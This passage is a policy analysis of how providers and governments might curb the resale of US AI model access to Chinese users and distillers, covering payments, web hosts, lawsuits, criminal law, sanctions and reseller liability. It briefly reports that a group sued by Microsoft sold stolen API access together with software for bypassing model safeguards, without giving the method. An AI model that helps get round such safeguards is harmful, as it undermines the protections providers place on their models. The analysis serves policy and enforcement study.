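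Chainalysis also found that payments from wallets it suspects have Chinese links rise above normal in the days after an American company releases a new model, but it says the data can't confirm the cause. An investigator could use this pattern to choose which wallets to examine, but it is far too weak to justify freezing one.

The second payment, which pays for the account itself, is probably a better target because it has to reach an American company. Suppose Anthropic finds 200 resold accounts, paid for with 200 cards from one issuer. The issuer may know that a single customer holds all the cards, and it can cancel them together. The customer then has to find another issuer, which takes longer than registering another account. Cancelling the cards wouldn't affect accounts that run on free credit.

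### Web hosts

Okta reported the reseller with 881 users to Cloudflare, a company that many websites use to filter traffic and hide their servers' addresses. According to The Hacker News, Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of the service's main website but appears to have "declined to take action" on the separate address that handled API requests.

The warning may have put off new customers. Existing customers' software used a separate API address, so they could presumably carry on. To interrupt the service, Cloudflare would have had to act on that address, and even then the operator could have moved it to another company.

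Governments can seize servers as part of a criminal case. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that in mid-2026, seven law enforcement agencies and six security firms took down 326 servers and 142 web domains used to spread malicious software. Removing the same number of relays would affect about 0.4% of the 80,000 that Team Cymru counted. Malware servers also often control thousands of infected computers, so removing a few can disable a whole network, whereas a relay usually serves only its own customers.

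### Lawsuits

The best-known lawsuit over resold model access began in December 2024, when Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. Microsoft alleged that they used API keys stolen from its customers to reach OpenAI models on its cloud service, then sold that access along with software for bypassing the models' safeguards.

The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group relied on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer the matter to criminal authorities. Microsoft also reported that members of the group had started blaming each other after the seizure. Coverage from that period doesn't show how the case ended or whether Microsoft recovered any money.

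Microsoft's suit shows that a provider can use a court to take over a reseller's website before knowing who the reseller is. But theft made the case easier, and a relay that pays for its accounts, or rents them from willing holders, has a better defence.

A provider could still sue for breach of contract. Some lawyers told the Wall Street Journal that American companies could sue Chinese rivals for distilling their models in violation of their terms, and claim lost sales from the resulting competition. In the version published by Hindustan Times, *Is China Stealing American AI?*, the lawyers add that conclusive evidence would be hard to gather, especially if the rival used middlemen abroad, and that a long court battle would bring little benefit in such a fast-moving industry. A copyright claim looks even weaker, because some legal specialists doubt that a model's answers count as intellectual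 property in the way a book does.

Damages against an ordinary reseller would be harder to calculate. Anthropic refuses to sell to a programmer in Chengdu, so it can't easily argue that a relay took her business. It could instead claim the cost of serving her. By SemiAnalysis's estimates, a fully used $100 monthly plan costs Anthropic about $400 more than it brings in, so 1,000 resold accounts could cost it $400,000 a month. That would justify suing a company able to pay damages, but not an anonymous operator with a rented server.

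### The case that Washington already has the tools

Dagher, Xiao and Feldman are more optimistic about what the government could do. In *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by Lawfare, they describe the resellers' business as illegal and argue that the US government has the tools to pursue them. In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) makes a related argument that policymakers could use existing law to stop American firms from selling training data to Chinese laboratories. That should be easier than stopping the resellers, since these firms are in the United States.

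Other analysts have named several of the laws that might apply to resold access. Each has a different weak point.

| Tool | Basis for using it | Main difficulty in a resale case |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Someone used a computer without authorisation | Proving more than a breach of the provider's terms |
| Wire fraud law | Someone lied in order to obtain money or property | Showing that access to a model counts as property |
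| Export controls | Someone supplied a controlled item without a licence | Showing that answering a request is an export |
| Entity List | A company poses a significant risk to US national security or foreign policy | A listing restricts goods that a reseller may not need |
| Financial sanctions | A person or company falls under a sanctions programme | Identifying the operator, and finding a programme that covers resale |

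Dagher, Xiao and Feldman correctly attribute the ban on people in China using Claude and ChatGPT to the companies that make them, whereas Chainalysis attributes it to the US government. This matters because a reseller who defies a company's ban has usually only broken a contract, so a prosecutor needs to find another offence to charge. Selling in defiance of a government ban may itself be an offence.

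### Criminal charges

War on the Rocks accepts that a breach of terms is usually a civil matter, but argues that a fraudulent scheme to gain and keep access falls under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the wire fraud laws. Its examples of deception are false identities, systems built to evade detection, and systematic attempts to get round security controls.

US courts have read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act narrowly. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who searched a licence plate database for money hadn't violated the Act, because he was allowed to use the database, although not for that purpose. A reseller with a valid Claude account could make a similar argument.

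An older case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), helps prosecutors. A federal appeals court ruled that a company broke the law by continuing to enter Facebook accounts after Facebook had told it to stop and tried to block its connection, even though the account holders had given permission. A relay that uses stand-ins' accounts is in much the same position once the provider has clearly withdrawn permission. A provider that hopes for a prosecution should therefore send known resellers written notice as well as close their accounts. The ruling came before *Van Buren*, though, and another court might not follow it.

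Lying to open an account can be wire fraud. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the fraud convictions of a contractor who won painting work by lying about a supplier, even though he did the painting. This suggests that a reseller can commit fraud even if he pays the full subscription price. But the lie must be aimed at obtaining money or property, and his lawyer could argue that access to a chatbot is neither. A prosecutor would have a simpler case against someone who lied to collect thousands of dollars in free credit, or who paid with stolen cards.

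Prosecutors have found hardware cases easier. In March 2026 the US Department of Justice charged three people with conspiring to divert advanced AI servers to China in violation of export laws (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Sending a server abroad is plainly an export, but it is uncertain whether a provider exports anything when it answers a request.

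### Sanctions and blacklists

Just Security proposes that the government use its existing powers in stages, with penalties that grow if a company keeps distilling American models. The government would use the Entity List, a trade blacklist run by the Commerce Department; a new executive order on sanctions; and a separate list of Chinese companies.

The US government was slow to act. In April 2026 it promised only to explore ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that it was due to blacklist more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, in mid-June but held back to avoid a dispute with Beijing. Uren also reports that in July the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". The agencies' statement of 8 September accused six companies but announced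 no penalty. It came a few weeks before Chinese President Xi Jinping was due to visit the United States, according to Rozen and Vicens (2026), in *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology*.

The penalties that followed in the autumn were for other conduct. On 19 October the government sanctioned five Chinese companies over the alleged theft of trade secrets about Google's AI technology. This was only the second time it had used the law in question, and the first time against Chinese companies, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026). On 23 November the Commerce Department added seven companies to the Entity List, including a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. That decision concerned advanced chips, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*.

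Blacklists appeal to the government because they require less evidence than a conviction. The November notice cited a significant risk that the seven companies were or could become involved in diverting chips, but no specific violation by Alibaba's subsidiary, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*. Alibaba denies diverting any chips and says it will challenge the listing. In October, a US judge blocked some of the restrictions resulting from the Pentagon's separate listing of Alibaba as a supporter of China's military.

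Being put on the Entity List would hurt relay operators much less than it would hurt Alibaba, because the list limits purchases of chips and other controlled technology, and relay operators don't buy chips. Financial sanctions would hurt them more, because American companies would have to stop dealing with them and stablecoin issuers would probably freeze their coins. But the government would first have to identify them, and few operators disclose who they are.

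Sanctions also strain diplomatic relations. A week after the October sanctions, China's commerce ministry published draft rules that would let it punish foreign companies accused of stealing Chinese trade secrets. The ministry could stop these companies from investing in China or trading with it, and bar their staff from entering. American companies with large businesses in China might therefore prefer that their government impose no sanctions.

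### Uren's reply

Uren doubts that any of this will stop the trade, because its customers include ordinary users as well as distillers. He expects sellers to adapt to any measure short of an outright ban, just as they have adapted to the providers' checks. He writes that the June export order probably did stop distillation of Fable, but only by stopping everyone from using the model.

He thinks action against specific companies is more promising. Anthropic suggested the same to Congress, pointing out that Alibaba is listed on the New York stock market and does business in the United States. Uren's objection is mainly political, since he doubted in July that the Trump administration would risk its relations with China over this. That objection is weaker now that the administration has sanctioned Chinese technology companies twice, in October and November, although not for using resold accounts.

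There is also some evidence that pressure on distillers works. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report, cites unnamed sources who said that providers' new safeguards against distillation had helped delay Z.AI's next model and had slowed Moonshot. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that efforts against distillation would probably affect some Chinese laboratories sooner than limits on computing power would, because those efforts interfere with the later stages of training.

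The evidence is weak because new American limits on overseas computing power also threatened to delay the same laboratories. It also concerns the providers' safeguards, not government action against resellers. Stopping distillation might achieve less than its opponents hope. Dean Ball of OpenAI doesn't believe distillation can explain the performance of Moonshot's Kimi K3, and according to War on the Rocks, ending distillation attacks would slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

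### How quickly a seller comes back

Whether Uren or the three Lawfare authors are right depends largely on how long it takes to replace whatever the government removes. Suppose a supplier operates for U days before enforcement removes it, and a replacement takes R days to appear. The share of time that its customers go without service is:

R / (U + R)

The figures below are invented, except the six hours for a relay, which is based on Qian's claim that a new one can be running within hours.

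| What enforcement removes | Time before removal | Time to replace | Time without service |
|---|---|---|---|
| A relay | 30 days | 6 hours | 0.8% |
| A bulk supplier of accounts | 30 days | 14 days | 32% |
| A front company's enterprise agreement | 180 days | 60 days | 25% |

Uren is probably right about relays. The authorities would have to close each new relay within six hours to deny a relay's customers service half the time, and no court works that fast. Even if one did, customers who keep a balance at a second relay would barely notice.

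Account suppliers and front companies look like better targets than relays if they take weeks to replace. Nobody has published a measurement of this. Providers could estimate it by closing all the accounts they can link to one supplier and timing how long a similar batch takes to appear. If replacement takes only a day or two, prosecuting suppliers won't achieve much more than closing relays.

Enforcement can also target data centres, which take far longer to replace than relays and are hard to hide. The Commerce Department's new rule, in force since 19 November, covers overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other restricted places. Some operators need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue.

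A large laboratory can't simply reopen under a new name. If the government can prove that such a laboratory bought resold access on a huge scale, penalizing it could eliminate a lot of demand at once. This would do little to stop the thousands of small customers, but they do much less harm.

### Sellers, servers and buyers in different countries

Suppose a seller in Shenzhen pays an Indonesian student to verify an Anthropic account, and a relay in an American data centre uses the account to give a programmer in Chengdu access. Anthropic can close the account, and an American court can order the host to hand over the server and its records. American prosecutors can charge the seller, but they probably can't have him arrested unless he leaves China, because China has no extradition treaty with the United States.

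Police in different countries cooperate when they all regard an act as a serious crime. According to Uren, German and US authorities took down a phishing service in July 2026, and Indonesian authorities arrested its developer. Phishing is a crime almost everywhere, but opening a Claude account for a stranger may violate only Anthropic's terms, so Indonesian police have much less reason to investigate it. They might take more interest in a broker who kept copies of villagers' ID cards.

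The Chinese government is in the best position to act against sellers in China. It wouldn't need to enforce Anthropic's terms, because most relays already break Chinese rules on registering AI services. But Qian writes that the government isn't especially motivated to stop Chinese developers from using advanced American models. This makes sense, since those developers help Chinese companies compete.

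TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* reports that Beijing has its own reasons to worry about relays, including the risk of cyber espionage. But the Ministry of State Security's warning was aimed at users, and a warning is a much milder step than arresting operators. If Beijing became stricter, it would probably start with large, visible sellers. That might reduce leaks of Chinese data, but some customers would move to smaller relays that are even harder to trace.

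### When an authorised reseller doesn't check

A front company can also buy from an authorised reseller, such as a cloud service or a local distributor. If the reseller never asks who owns the company, who should be responsible for the breach?

Legal 500's *Artificial Intelligence And OFAC Sanctions* (2026) explains that existing US sanctions apply to AI services, including API access, as they do to other services. For example, Americans may not supply certain information technology services to Russia, directly or indirectly. A US company may therefore be violating sanctions even when a distributor in a third country makes the sale, and it can face civil penalties even if it didn't know about the violation.

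No comparable ban covers everyone in China. An authorised reseller that serves a barred Chinese company usually breaches only its agreement with the provider, so the provider decides whether to punish it. But the provider earns money from the sale and may not want to lose a valuable partner.

The reseller should normally bear the main responsibility, because it deals with the customer and can most easily check who the customer is. It knows who signed the contract and which bank account the payment came from, while the provider may see only requests from a cloud service. But if the provider notices that those requests look like distillation and doesn't warn the reseller, it should share the responsibility.

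The penalty also has to be large enough to deter resellers. Suppose a reseller sells $1 million of access to a front company and keeps 10%, or $100,000. If it thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, having to give up the $100,000 would cost it only $10,000 on average, so it would still profit from not checking the buyer. The penalty would have to exceed $1 million for its average cost to outweigh the reseller's profit.

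Automatic liability for every bad customer would go too far. A cloud company with a million customers will miss some front companies however carefully it checks, and if it were liable for them, it might refuse all small firms from Singapore or Dubai. A fairer rule would protect a reseller that had identified the customer's beneficial owners, kept the records, and acted promptly on warnings. The reseller would lose that protection if it had ignored an obvious sign, such as a month-old company with no website that wanted $1 million of access.

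Some resellers would then collect the right documents without reading them. The provider could test for this by having a fictitious front company apply for access and seeing whether the reseller asks who owns it. The reseller should also be responsible for any smaller distributors it appoints, or it could avoid the duty by selling through them. These checks would cost a small distributor proportionately more than they would cost Amazon, so a provider could require the full set only for large contracts and restricted tiers.
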